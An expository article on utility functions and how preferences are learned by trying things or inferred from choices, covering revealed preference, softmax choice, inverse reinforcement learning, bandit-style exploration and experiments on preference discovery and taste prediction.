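# Learning a utility function from experience and inferring it from observed choices

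## Utility functions, and two ways of finding out what someone wants

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that an agent prefers. Economists use utility functions to explain and predict what people buy. Computer scientists use the closely related reward function to train machines and to work out what people want from them. Nobody can look up a person's utility function, but the person can learn about it by trying things and noticing how good they are, and someone else can infer it from the person's choices.

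*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes a viewer on a film-streaming service who does not yet know which films they like and explores a range of genres before settling on thrillers. Meanwhile, a recommender system has to infer the viewer's tastes from the same choices. In the early weeks the viewer plays many films that disappoint them, and a recommender that treats every play as a settled judgement will offer more of them. The viewer is the agent, whose utility is being inferred, and the recommender is the observer.

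### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to an agent, and comparative because it evaluates one item relative to another, unlike calling something "good". A utility function u represents an agent's preferences if u(X) is greater than u(Y) exactly when the agent prefers X to Y.

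Not every set of preferences has such a function. The preferences must be complete, meaning that the agent can rank any two options (ties allowed), and transitive, meaning that an agent who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, also ranks X at least as high as Z. A viewer who prefers thrillers to comedies, comedies to documentaries, and documentaries to thrillers has no utility function, because no three numbers can match all three preferences. Milder failures of transitivity are easy to find. Suppose 1,000 cups of coffee each contain one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups will be indifferent between them, but may still much prefer the first cup to the last.

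How much the numbers mean depends on what the agent ranks. If it ranks only sure outcomes, only the order of the numbers matters. Economists call this ordinal utility. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 for thriller, comedy and documentary represent the same preferences as 100, 7 and −4, because any transformation that keeps the order of the scores leaves the preferences they represent unchanged.

Cardinal utility also measures the size of the gaps between outcomes, which are usually found by offering the agent gambles. In an example from Arbital's *Utility function*, an agent assigns a utility of 0 to no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate, and ranks gambles by expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. An even chance of chocolate or nothing is then worth 4, vanilla for certain is worth 5, and a 70 per cent chance of chocolate is worth 5.6. The agent therefore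 prefers the 70 per cent gamble to vanilla, and vanilla to the even gamble. Doubling all the utilities and adding 5 gives 5, 15 and 21. The three options are then worth 13, 15 and 16.2, so the agent chooses as before. Squaring the original utilities gives 0, 25 and 64, which keeps the order of the flavours, but the agent now prefers the even gamble, worth 32, to vanilla, worth 25.

Multiplying a cardinal utility function by a positive number and adding a constant (a positive affine transformation) therefore preserves what it represents, while other order-preserving changes generally do not. The transformation leaves the ratios between differences in utility unchanged. In the ice-cream case, the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60 per cent as large as the step from nothing to vanilla, whatever units the observer picks. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so it makes no sense to say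 that chocolate has "twice the utility" of something else.

### Choosing an option and living through it

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, used "utility" in a more tangible sense, to refer to pleasure and pain, and many nineteenth-century economists followed him. Vilfredo Pareto later argued that social scientists should use only rankings of preferences, because nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and modern economics developed on that basis.

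*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes decision utility, the weight an option has in choosing, from experienced utility, how good or bad the option proves when someone lives through it. In its example, a patient with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock and is again indifferent between the toasters. They have equal decision utility for him even though their experienced utilities differ greatly.

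Economists ignored experienced utility because it seemed impossible to measure and because choices seemed to make it redundant, since a rational agent who cares about pleasure will choose whatever gives the most of it. Kahneman and his colleagues dispute both reasons. In one experiment they report, people watched sixteen plotless film clips, half pleasant (such as a coral reef) and half unpleasant (such as an amputation), and moved a sliding knob to record how they felt from moment to moment. Some clips lasted about 45 seconds and others about 120. The viewers' later ratings followed the average of how they felt at the most intense moment and in the final moments, with mean correlations of 0.77 for the pleasant clips and 0.69 for the unpleasant ones. Once the researchers controlled for that average, a clip's length was almost unrelated to its rating.

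Memory of this kind can lead people to choose more pain. In the main cold-water experiment, 32 people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the experimenter warmed the water to 15°C. The longer trial included all the discomfort of the shorter one and more. When asked which trial to repeat, 69 per cent chose the longer one, including 17 of the 21 people whose reported pain fell markedly over the last 30 seconds. In a repeat of the experiment with 37 new participants, 65 per cent chose the longer trial.

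The episodes were short and passive, and none mixed pleasure with pain, so the exact pattern may not hold for a holiday or a career. The participants' error also depended on how they learned about the options, since people who compared descriptions of a long and a short trial side by side almost always picked the short one. Still, the results refute the claim that choices always track experience in people with ordinary memories. They also complicate learning from experience, because an agent learns from what it remembers, and people remember what happened selectively.

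Kahneman and his colleagues apply their measure only after a separate value judgement that experience is what matters. They do not claim that pleasure is all anyone should want. A person may sit through a harrowing documentary because they think it is important, and a low enjoyment score would not make that choice a mistake.

### Revealed preference and the weak axiom

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choice, without reference to mental states, an approach that became known as revealed preference. *Revealing preference discovery* (Ferreira and Gravel, 2024) sets out a version in which an agent reveals a preference for X over Y by choosing X from a menu that also contained Y. The preference is strict if the agent does not also choose Y.

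An observer can always draw up such a list of revealed preferences. For the list to make sense as a ranking, the choices have to agree with one another, and the best-known test of agreement is the weak axiom of revealed preference. If an agent ever picks X when Y is available, the agent must never pick Y and reject X from another menu that offers both. Consider two viewers who each choose from every possible menu of three genres:

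| Menu | First viewer picks | Second viewer picks |
|---|---|---|
| Thriller, comedy, documentary | Thriller | Comedy |
| Thriller, comedy | Thriller | Thriller |
| Thriller, documentary | Thriller | Thriller |
| Comedy, documentary | Comedy | Comedy |

The first viewer's choices satisfy the axiom, and a ranking of thriller first, comedy second and documentary third explains all four. The second viewer's choices violate it. This viewer picks comedy over thriller when a documentary is on the menu and thriller over comedy when it is not, so no fixed ranking of the three genres fits.

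A violation does not necessarily mean that the agent is confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in the bowl but would take an apple if there were also an orange. Another guest stays for tea when the alternative is going home, but goes home when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Both appear to break the weak axiom because the observer's description of the options leaves out something relevant to the choice. Erna's apple is the last piece of fruit in one case but not the other, and the second guest learns something about the host from the offer of cocaine.

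Choices can also pass the test and still form a cycle. Suppose an observer sees only menus of two, and the viewer takes thriller over comedy, comedy over documentary and documentary over thriller. No single pair contradicts any other, so the weak axiom holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Preferences* explains the remedy, a strong axiom that rules out contradictions along chains of choices of any length. If the observer also saw the viewer choose from all three genres, the weak axiom would be enough to expose the inconsistency, since whichever genre the viewer took, they would already have chosen another over it in a pair.

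Learning also complicates inferring preferences from choices. The classical theory treats an agent's choices as an unordered collection, but Ferreira and Gravel point out that real choices happen in order. A viewer offered a comedy and a thriller in January may take the comedy, find it dull, and take the thriller from the same menu in March. No fixed strict ranking produces both choices, even though the viewer's tastes may have stayed the same while the viewer learned more about them.

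Scholars disagree about what we learn when we infer preferences from choices. Behaviourists hold that a preference is just a pattern in actual or potential choices. Mentalists hold that a preference is a state of mind, which a choice can be evidence for but is not identical to. Most economists have not gone as far towards behaviourism as Samuelson did. Mentalists can still apply the method to machines or institutions, which they think have no states of mind, as long as the behaviour fits a ranking. But asking whether a choice misrepresents a taste only makes sense if tastes are more than choices.

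### Choices that follow one another

Choosing from a menu of films is a one-off decision. For sequences of decisions, researchers use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. A state is the situation the agent is in, and an action is something it can do there. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that depends on the state and the action. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1.

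Say that a viewer has two free evenings and sets γ at 0.5. Tonight the choice is between a comedy, with a reward of 5, and the first half of a two-part drama, with a reward of 3. After the comedy, the best film available tomorrow gives 2. After the first half of the drama, tomorrow brings the second half, which gives 8. The Q-value of an action adds its immediate reward to the discounted value of what the agent can expect afterwards if it goes on to act as well as possible:

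Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the best Q(s′, a′) in the next state s′)

The comedy has a Q-value of 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, and the drama has a Q-value of 3 + 0.5 × 8 = 7. A viewer who maximises Q-value picks the drama, although the comedy is more enjoyable tonight. An observer who ignored the second evening would wrongly conclude that the viewer enjoys the drama more than the comedy.

People do not always pick the best option, and the softmax choice rule (also called Boltzmann choice) accounts for this by making the probability of each action proportional to exp(β × Q), where β measures how closely choice follows value. At β = 1, the viewer chooses the drama about 73 per cent of the time. At β = 0 both options are equally likely, and at β = 5 the viewer chooses the drama more than 99 per cent of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies this rule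 with the multinomial logit model that the economist Daniel McFadden published in 1974. In McFadden's setting, the Q-value becomes the part of utility that the analyst can model, and a random term covers influences the analyst does not observe.

The same formula can be read in at least two ways. The 27 per cent of evenings on which the viewer plays the comedy could be slips, or evenings when the viewer was in the mood for a comedy. A fixed β also does not make the agent a learner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues stress that softmax choice models an inability to optimise, and they must separately assume that the agent's estimates of its rewards improve over time.

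### What the agent has to go on, and what the observer has

Identification is the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer. Heckman (2023), in lecture slides on a survey by the econometrician Arthur Lewbel, describes it as whether the population that generates the data uniquely determines a model's features. The economist Tjalling Koopmans coined the term "identifiability" in 1949. According to *A general theory of identification* (2020), he wanted to distinguish clearly between errors from small samples and limits that remain even with infinitely many observations.

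In the two-part drama example, an observer who watches the viewer face the choice ten times and counts seven dramas has a rough estimate of the 73 per cent. Ten thousand repetitions would give an excellent one. But Q-values of 107 and 106 produce the same 73 per cent as 7 and 6, so no number of repetitions will show which pair is correct. Economists call such explanations observationally equivalent. The problem is general because softmax choices depend only on differences between the actions' Q-values and so do not fully determine the underlying reward, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains in detail.

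When the agent is still learning, the observer faces a further handicap. Write s for a state, a for an action and r for the reward that followed it. After t steps the agent has lived through

s₁, a₁, r₁, s₂, a₂, r₂, …, sₜ, aₜ, rₜ

and the observer has seen

s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, sₜ, aₜ.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues build their model on this difference. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed sequences of actions, usually assumes that the agent already acts more or less optimally. In their model, the agent is still learning to do so from its rewards, and the observer never sees those rewards.

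Imagine two viewers who each watch a documentary, then a comedy, then another comedy. The first gets rewards of 2, 8 and 8, and the second gets 6, 7 and 7. Their viewing histories are identical, but if the service dropped its comedies, the second viewer would be nearly as well off with documentaries, while the first might cancel the subscription. An observer who sees only these histories can still infer something about the rewards, because earlier rewards influence the agent's later choices. A genre that someone tries once and abandons was probably disappointing. How disappointing the observer should infer it was depends on what else was on offer and how quickly this viewer gives up on things. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that how much an observer can infer depends on how the agent learns.

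Researchers can narrow the gap by asking people about their experiences. Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning by consuming in the lab*, had people choose repeatedly between musical styles and rate their satisfaction after each choice. The ratings approximated the agent's own record. A streaming service that invites ratings does something similar. However, a rating is still only a report of an experience, and not everyone gives one.

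The agent's record also contains no reward for anything the agent has never tried. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2018), in *Preference Discovery*, mention that one of them long believed she would dislike celeriac but liked it when she finally ate some. In their model, an agent has a fixed true utility function but chooses according to beliefs about it. Suppose she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that celeriac is worth −2 to her and a 20 per cent chance that it is worth 5. Its expected utility is 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 5 = −0.6, so if she considers only tonight's dinner she will not choose it, even though its true utility to her is 5. An observer could correctly infer from her refusal that celeriac has negative decision utility for her, but would be wrong to conclude that she would dislike eating it.

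### Two meanings of "value learning"

The celeriac eater knew what celeriac was and where to buy it, but not how much she would like it. Cooke (2017), in *Preference discovery and experimentation*, calls this taste uncertainty and models an agent who learns the utility of an object by consuming it. Taste uncertainty differs from uncertainty about the world, such as not knowing whether a restaurant is open or how an auction works.

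Economists distinguish "institutional learning", in which people learn about objective circumstances, from "value learning", in which they learn about their own tastes rather than someone else's. Delaney and colleagues take these terms from a 2005 article by Jacinto Braga and Chris Starmer.

In writing on AI, "value learning" instead means a machine's attempt to work out what people value. *Anchoring vs Taste*, a forum post, describes the aim as learning "the values/preferences/reward functions of a human". Braga and Starmer would apply the term to the film viewer who discovers a liking for thrillers, while AI researchers would apply it to the recommender. Delaney and colleagues call the viewer's kind of learning "preference discovery", which avoids the ambiguity.

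## How an agent learns its own tastes by trying things

An agent usually has to give something up to find out whether it likes something new. A viewer who spends the evening on an unfamiliar documentary cannot spend it on a thriller. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists study this trade-off as a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. Each pull may win money and gives the gambler evidence about that machine, but not about the others. To win as much as possible over the evening, the gambler has to divide the pulls between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that might be better. Economists use the word experimentation for choosing an option partly to learn from it, and computer scientists call this exploration.

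For an agent unsure of its own tastes, the machines are dishes or films, and the payout is how much the agent turns out to like each one. The agent is learning about itself rather than about machines, but the math is the same as the gambler's.

### Two ways to update an estimate

Suppose an office worker has a familiar lunch that is worth 6 to her. A new stall sells a dish she has never eaten. She thinks there is a 0.4 probability that the dish is worth 10 to her and a 0.6 probability that it is worth 2, which gives it an expected value of 5.2.

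If a single meal settled the matter, her 0.4 would jump to 1 or drop to 0. Meals are often less informative than that, because the cook has a bad day or the diner has a cold. Say that a dish worth 10 to her on average gives her a pleasant meal 80 per cent of the time, while a dish worth 2 on average does so 30 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule then tells her how far one pleasant meal should raise her probability that the dish is worth 10:

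(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64

The dish is now worth 2 + 8 × 0.64 = 7.12 to her on average, more than the familiar lunch is worth. A second pleasant meal would raise the probability to about 0.83. If the first meal had disappointed her, the probability would have fallen to 0.08 / 0.50 = 0.16 and the average to 3.28.

Before she eats, a pleasant meal and a disappointing one are equally likely, so her expected estimate after the meal is the average of 7.12 and 3.28, which is 5.2, the same as her current estimate. The meal still has value as information because it may raise her estimate above 6 and so change what she orders next.

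Q-learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, requires no probabilities. The agent keeps one number for each option and moves it part of the way towards whatever reward it has just received:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1, and the difference in brackets is the prediction error. With α at 0.5 and a starting estimate of 5.2, the estimate rises to 7.6, 8.8 and then 9.4 if a dish gives 10 every time, and falls to 3.6, 2.8 and then 2.4 if it gives 2 every time.

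When a choice affects what the agent can do afterwards, the full update adds the discounted value of the best next action to the reward:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q(s′, a′) in the next state s′) − Q(s, a)]

In the earlier example, a viewer chose between a comedy and a two-part drama, with true Q-values of 6 and 7 and γ at 0.5. Suppose the viewer starts with every estimate at zero, sets α at 0.5, and in each round spends one pair of evenings on each plan. In the first round, the opening half of the drama gives a reward of 3, but the estimate for the second half is still zero, so the opening half's estimate rises only to 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The next evening, the second half gives 8, and its estimate rises to 0.5 × 8 = 4. In the second round, the update for the opening half includes the discounted value of that 4, which raises its estimate to 1.5 + 0.5 × (3 + 0.5 × 4 − 1.5) = 3.25.

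| After round | Comedy | First half of drama | Second half of drama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 3.25 | 6.00 |
| 3 | 4.88 | 4.63 | 7.00 |
| 4 | 5.38 | 5.56 | 7.50 |

The comedy has the higher estimate for the first three rounds, but the drama has the higher estimate after the fourth, even though the viewer's rewards stay the same throughout. A viewer who stopped comparing after the third round would have settled on the wrong plan.

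The two methods also differ in whether the agent can plan its trials. The office worker knows how unsure she is, so she can calculate whether a trial is worthwhile. A Q-learner doesn't record how reliable its estimates are, so 5.2 could be a guess or the average of a thousand lunches. If it always chose the option with the highest estimate, it would eat the familiar lunch for ever. Programmers therefore add a rule that makes it experiment, such as softmax. With β at 1 and estimates of 6 for the familiar lunch and 5.2 for the new dish, it would order the new dish about 31 per cent of the time.

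### What a first taste is worth

In the simpler case, where the office worker learns how much she likes a dish from one meal, whether she should try the new dish depends on how many lunches she has left at this office. If she has one, she should take the familiar dish, which is worth 6, because the new one is worth only 5.2 on average. If she has two, she should try the new dish first. That lunch is worth 5.2 on average. At the second lunch, she orders the new dish again if it proved to be worth 10 and otherwise returns to the familiar one, for an average of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6. The total is 12.8, compared with 12 for two familiar lunches.

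Trying the dish lowers her expected utility today by 6 − 5.2 = 0.8. But it gives her a 0.4 chance of gaining 4 at every later lunch, an expected gain of 1.6 per lunch, so one later lunch is enough to make up for the loss.

If she thinks the chance of a 10 is only 0.2, the new dish averages 3.6, which is 2.4 less than her usual dish, and the expected gain at each later lunch falls to 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Three later lunches only make up the 2.4, so with four lunches in all her expected total is 24 either way. She needs at least five lunches for trying the dish to raise her expected total, which is then 30.8 instead of 30. She should therefore try it early or not at all, because once only four lunches remain, she has nothing to gain by trying it.

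A better familiar lunch has a similar effect. If it were worth 8 and the chance of a 10 were still 0.4, a trial would lose 2.8 on average and gain 0.8 per later lunch, so she would again need five lunches instead of two to make the trial worthwhile. The spread of her beliefs matters too. If she knew a dish was worth exactly 5.2, it would never be worth trying, however many lunches remained, because the result could not change what she ordered later.

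### How learning stops

It might seem that an agent with unlimited time would eventually try everything. Whether it does so depends on how much it cares about the future. Suppose the office worker expects to eat at this office indefinitely but has a daily discount factor of γ. A gain of 1 at every later lunch is then worth γ / (1 − γ) today. For the dish with a 0.2 chance of being worth 10, a trial pays if

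0.8 × γ / (1 − γ) > 2.4

which requires γ to be above 0.75. At 0.9 the future gains are worth 7.2 and she tries the dish. At 0.7 they are worth about 1.87 and she does not. The next day she has the same beliefs and faces the same calculation, so she declines again, and she goes on declining every day after that.

Economists call this settled state incomplete learning. If she is right about the odds, one such dish in five would have been worth 10 to her, and in that case she loses 4 at every lunch by never trying it. She has still reasoned correctly, given her beliefs and her impatience.

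An agent can also get stuck after trying something. In the earlier case where one meal is only a hint, with a 0.4 chance that the dish is worth 10 and γ at 0.7, the office worker tries the dish because a pleasant meal would be enough to make her switch. If the meal disappoints her, her probability that the dish is worth 10 falls to 0.16. Trying it again would now mean an expected loss of 2.72 on that meal, and even a meal that revealed the whole truth would bring expected future gains of only about 1.49. She never orders the dish again, so her belief stays at 0.16. If the dish is really worth 10 to her, there is a 20 per cent chance that the first meal disappoints her and she gives it up for good.

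The idea goes back to Michael Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974), which considers a seller who does not know how demand depends on price. Trying an unfamiliar price gives the seller information but may lose sales. Rothschild showed that a seller choosing among a finite set of prices may never learn the true demand, even when following the best possible policy over an unlimited future. The seller is learning about customers, which Braga and Starmer would call institutional learning, but the same reasoning applies to an agent learning about itself.

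### Which tastes stay unlearned

*A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025) applies this reasoning to a consumer's whole range of goods. In an earlier, 2018 version of the theory, an agent called Alice encounters a random basket of fruit in each period and has a fixed income to spend. One good, which Delaney and colleagues compare to bread, is always available, and she knows its value. Her beliefs about the other goods may be wrong, but once she eats at least a "nibble" of a fruit, she knows exactly how much she likes it and never forgets.

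The nibble has a minimum size for a reason. If Alice could learn from a crumb that cost her almost nothing, she would eventually learn all her tastes. Because she has to buy a whole nibble, she always gives up some bread or some other fruit to do so. She tries an unattractive-looking fruit i when

U − Uᵢ < δ × φᵢ

Here U is the most utility she can expect from today's basket, given her current beliefs, and Uᵢ is the most she can expect if the basket must include a nibble of fruit i. The difference, U − Uᵢ, is the expected utility she gives up today by trying the fruit. The term φᵢ is the expected future gain from knowing her taste for the fruit, and δ is her discount factor. For the office worker with two lunches left, U − Uᵢ is 0.8, φᵢ is 1.6 and δ is 1.

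With unlimited time, Alice is sure to learn her taste for any affordable fruit that she expects to be better than bread, because it will eventually appear with only bread as the alternative. She will never learn her taste for a fruit that she expects to be worse than bread if, in every basket and under any beliefs she could come to hold, she would lose more by nibbling it than she would gain later. For other fruits, whether she learns her taste depends on luck. Suppose she thinks poorly of rhubarb and only slightly better of kumquats. If she meets rhubarb first, with only bread as the alternative, she may try it. If she has already discovered that she loves kumquats, knowing about rhubarb is worth less to her and she may never try it.

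Several kinds of good are likely to remain untried. Alice has fewer chances to try a rare fruit, and fewer chances to use what she learns. A high price or a large minimum purchase raises the cost of a trial. She is also less likely to try a fruit that makes a poor first impression or tends to appear beside attractive alternatives. Under the theory, certain people are also less likely to experiment. Impatient people put less weight on the future gains, and people with short lives have less time to collect them. People on low incomes will buy less of the fruit even if they like it, and some cannot afford a nibble. Risk-averse people dislike the gamble. Delaney and colleagues point out that these characteristics are common in groups that are already disadvantaged, and that failing to learn their tastes would add to the disadvantage.

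Greater uncertainty about a fruit can make Alice more or less willing to try it. If she expects it to be worse than bread, wider uncertainty makes a trial more attractive, because it raises the chance of a pleasant surprise and she can always go back to bread. If she expects it to be better than bread but is risk-averse, wider uncertainty may put her off a fruit she would otherwise have bought.

Because Alice tries the things that look good to her, her beliefs about the goods she has not tried should also become too pessimistic on average, even if she is not gloomy by temperament. Suppose that two fruits are both worth 7. Alice guesses 10 for one and 4 for the other, so her errors of +3 and −3 cancel out. She buys the fruit she has overrated and corrects her guess to 7. She doesn't try the other, so she still believes it is worth 4, and her average error across the two fruits is now −1.5.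 Delaney and colleagues offer this as an informal argument, not a theorem.

While Alice is learning, she will sometimes pick one bundle over another and later do the opposite. These choice reversals become rarer, and with unlimited time their probability falls to zero. Her choices may still settle on a pattern that does not match her true tastes, because she may stop trying things before she has tried everything. Her choices would then look as consistent as those of an agent who had tried everything. The loss of utility from her mistakes shrinks over time but need not disappear.

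Most of the model's simplifications make learning easier than it is in life. Alice needs only one nibble, can tell how much each fruit on her plate contributes, and has a perfect memory. One simplification makes learning harder, because tasting an apple teaches her nothing about pears. *Learning own preferences through consumption* (Kapera, 2022) gives the consumer probabilities over whole rankings of goods, so trying one good can teach her about others, which Kapera calls indirect learning. In the lunch example, a good meal at a similar stall might raise the chance that the new dish is worth 10 from 0.2 to 0.4, and the dish would then be worth trying with only two lunches left. A bad meal there could stop the office worker from ever trying it.

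### An experiment with invented fruit

Testing the theory with real food is difficult because researchers cannot know how much a participant would like a food such as celeriac. Delaney and colleagues therefore assigned tastes to their participants. In February 2018 they recruited people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Of the 1,252 people who signed up, 646 finished. Most of those who dropped out had not made any choices, probably because of server failures.

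Each participant played for either 10 or 20 rounds and had either 3 or 6 units of money to spend in each. Bread was always on sale and earned 65 points per unit. There were also ten fruits with made-up names. In any round, five of them each had a 25 per cent chance of being on sale, and the other five each had a 50 per cent chance. Everything cost 1 per unit. The computer drew a true value between 50 and 80 points for each fruit and kept it fixed for the whole game, but participants at first saw only a "starting guess", equal to the true value plus a random error. The errors ranged up to 25 points either way for some participants and up to 49 for others. Once a participant bought a unit of a fruit, the software replaced the guess with the true value. Points converted to cash at 1,000 to the dollar, and participants earned $4.80 on average, plus 50 cents for completing a questionnaire.

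A participant who guesses that a fruit is worth 58 points would expect to lose 7 points by buying one unit of it instead of bread. If the true value turned out to be 78, she would gain 13 points on every later unit she bought in place of bread.

This is known as an induced-utility design. Because the researchers set the true values, they could measure exactly what each participant had failed to learn. Participants all started out equally ignorant, and none could grow tired of a fruit. The drawback is that participants didn't have to notice whether they liked something, because the software displayed the answer, so the experiment only tests when people stop sampling.

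By the end of the longer game, participants had tried an average of about 87 per cent of the goods, including bread, and this share had levelled off.

| | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Tried every good | 15.9% | 50.2% |
| Tried every fruit better than bread | 25.9% | 57.9% |
| Tried every fruit whose starting guess beat bread | 59.4% | 89.3% |
| Earnings in the last round, as a share of the maximum | 90.7% | 95.4% |

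Participants in the longer game had seen 98.5 per cent of the goods on average, so lack of opportunity explains little of the gap there. About a third of participants in each game (35.5 per cent in the shorter and 32.8 per cent in the longer) had tried everything that looked better than bread but had missed at least one fruit that was actually better. Delaney and colleagues regard these people as candidates for permanent losses. The share drops to between 12 and 13 per cent if the researchers assume that participants take full account of what they could learn from a trial, and so would also try fruits that look somewhat worse than bread.

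In the longer game, participants learned an average of about one new value per round in rounds 2 to 6, but only 0.08 per round in rounds 15 to 18. Three-quarters of them tried nothing new in the last five rounds. Delaney and colleagues take this as support for the view that some tastes would never be learned. That is hard to establish from a finite game, because a participant with only a few rounds left has little reason to try anything new, even if she would have kept trying new things in a longer game.

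The losses in points were small, partly because the design made no fruit worth more than 80, so someone who bought only bread would still have earned at least 81 per cent of the maximum. Choosing the wrong career or house could lead to far larger losses, and people cannot try many of either.

Participants became too pessimistic, as predicted. In the first round, the average error in their beliefs was −0.2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. By the last round, it was −2.9 points in the shorter game and −2.0 in the longer one. In the longer game, the average error for fruits that participants had still not tried was −15.3 points, about half the range of true values.

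**Choice reversals.** Delaney and colleagues counted a reversal whenever a participant bought more of A than of B in one round and more of B than of A in another, with both on sale each time. They report that reversals happened mainly in early rounds, but they base this on a regression, not a count for each round. The regression shows no trend across all rounds after the first, which they attribute to participants needing a history of choices before they can contradict it. From round 6 onwards, the fitted chance of a reversal falls by 0.6 percentage points with each round. For a participant in the longer game with the smaller budget and the more accurate guesses, it falls from roughly 30 per cent in round 6 to 21 per cent in round 20.

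That is a decline, but reversals remain common even when hardly anyone is still learning. The underlying decline may be larger, because a longer history contains more past choices to contradict. Carelessness also contributes to reversals. In 21 per cent of all choices, participants bought a good they had already tried when they knew that another good on sale had a higher value. Most of these mistakes were small, and in nearly two-thirds of them the difference was less than 10 points. Experimentation therefore cannot account for all the instability in the data, which makes it harder for an observer to infer tastes from such choices.

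**What predicted failure to learn.** The regression results mostly match the theory:

- A fruit that appeared half the time was about 11 percentage points more likely to have been a participant's purchase by any given round than one that appeared a quarter of the time.
- With the smaller range of error, each extra 10 points on the starting guess raised the chance of a trial by several percentage points. The fruit's true value made almost no difference once the researchers held the guess constant.
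- Participants with the larger budget were 6.5 points more likely to have tried a given good, and those with the longer game 14.5 points more likely.
- Attractive alternatives reduced the chance of a trial slightly.
- The wider range of error made people about 15 points more likely to try the fruits with the lowest guesses and about 15 points less likely to try those with the highest.

The theory predicts that people who plan ahead will experiment most at the start of a long game, but participants in the shorter game tried more of the available goods in the first round. Delaney and colleagues have no explanation for this. After the first round, participants in the longer game did learn faster. On the whole, people behaved more like shoppers who try what already looks good than like Alice, who works out what a trial could teach her. The experiment did not vary price, the size of a nibble,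 patience or attitudes to risk, so it did not test those parts of the theory.

### Predicting a taste without trying

All this would matter less if people could predict what they would like. Kahneman and colleagues contrast two economists' views on this. Tibor Scitovsky argued in 1976 that people understand their own enjoyment poorly, and that American consumers buy too much comfort and too little pleasure. He had no measurements of experience, so he relied on his readers' intuitions. Gary Becker assumed in 1996 that people correctly foresee how their current consumption will change their later preferences, and that they take this into account when they choose.

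In *Predicting a changing taste*, Kahneman and Snell (1992) had people predict how much they would like something after a week of daily exposure, then exposed them to it and measured how their liking changed. The main study used plain yogurt, a pilot study used ice cream, and both also used short pieces of music. People most often predicted that their liking would fall, even in cases where it rose or where a dislike faded. The changes that individuals predicted had little or no correlation with the changes they experienced.

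The psychologist Paul Rozin recalls in *Paul Rozin: Time management* (2009) that he and Karlene Hanko later repeated the finding. Twenty students and twenty of their parents used two unfamiliar foods and two unfamiliar body products for a week. They underestimated how much their liking for these products would change. The parents had lived with their own tastes for at least 20 years longer, but predicted no better than the students.

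Errors of this kind distort an agent's estimate of what a trial is worth. An office worker who wrongly expects to tire of a new dish will underestimate how often she would enjoy it at later lunches, and may decide that it is not worth trying. Kahneman and colleagues add that most people do not know how strongly familiarity alone increases liking.

Loewenstein and Adler (1995), in *A Bias in the Prediction of Tastes*, found that people mispredicted their own tastes only minutes ahead. They used the endowment effect, the tendency to value an object more once one owns it. In their first experiment, students looked at a mug with their university's logo and predicted the lowest price at which they would sell it if it were theirs. The experimenter then gave them the mug and a real chance to sell it. At Carnegie Mellon University, students predicted an average of $3.73 but then asked for $5.40.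 At the University of Pittsburgh, the figures were $3.27 and $4.56. Students who had made no prediction asked for slightly more than those who had.

Those students had no financial reason to predict carefully, so the second experiment added one. Among 106 people on executive courses at Northwestern University, some received a mug and named a selling price, which averaged $5.96. Others without a mug chose between one and various sums of money, and valued it at $4.05. A further 53 people had a 50 per cent chance of winning a mug and had to set, in advance, the selling price that would apply if they won. Their average was $4.16. If they had foreseen the effect of ownership perfectly, they would have asked for about $5.96, and if they had not foreseen it at all, about $4.05. Their error was therefore (5.96 − 4.16) / (5.96 − 4.05), or 94 per cent, of what it would have been with no foresight.

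These studies count against Becker's assumption, but none of them measured how well people predict their first reaction to something they have never tried, which was the celeriac eater's problem. They tested whether people could foresee how repetition or ownership would change their liking for an object they could already see or sample. Whether a week of yogurt reveals a taste or creates one is a separate question. Delaney and colleagues also cite a 1990 study in which Kahneman and Snell judged people to be fairly good at predicting how they would feel about familiar, immediate experiences.

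The theory of incomplete learning is compatible with a good deal of foresight. In the fruit experiment, every starting guess was related to the truth, yet many participants still missed fruits they would have profited from. Delaney and colleagues point out that losses can persist as long as guesses don't match true values perfectly. With better foresight, fewer good things look bad, but the agent is also more confident in rejecting those that still do.

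Loewenstein and Adler suggest two reasons why people do not get better at such forecasts with practice. People rarely acquire an object and then face losing it straight away, so they seldom notice how attached they have become. They also tend to forget their earlier attitudes and assume that they always felt as they do now. Someone who no longer remembers expecting to dislike celeriac has learned something about celeriac without learning how far to trust their next bad first impression.

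## Whether experience reveals a preference or creates one

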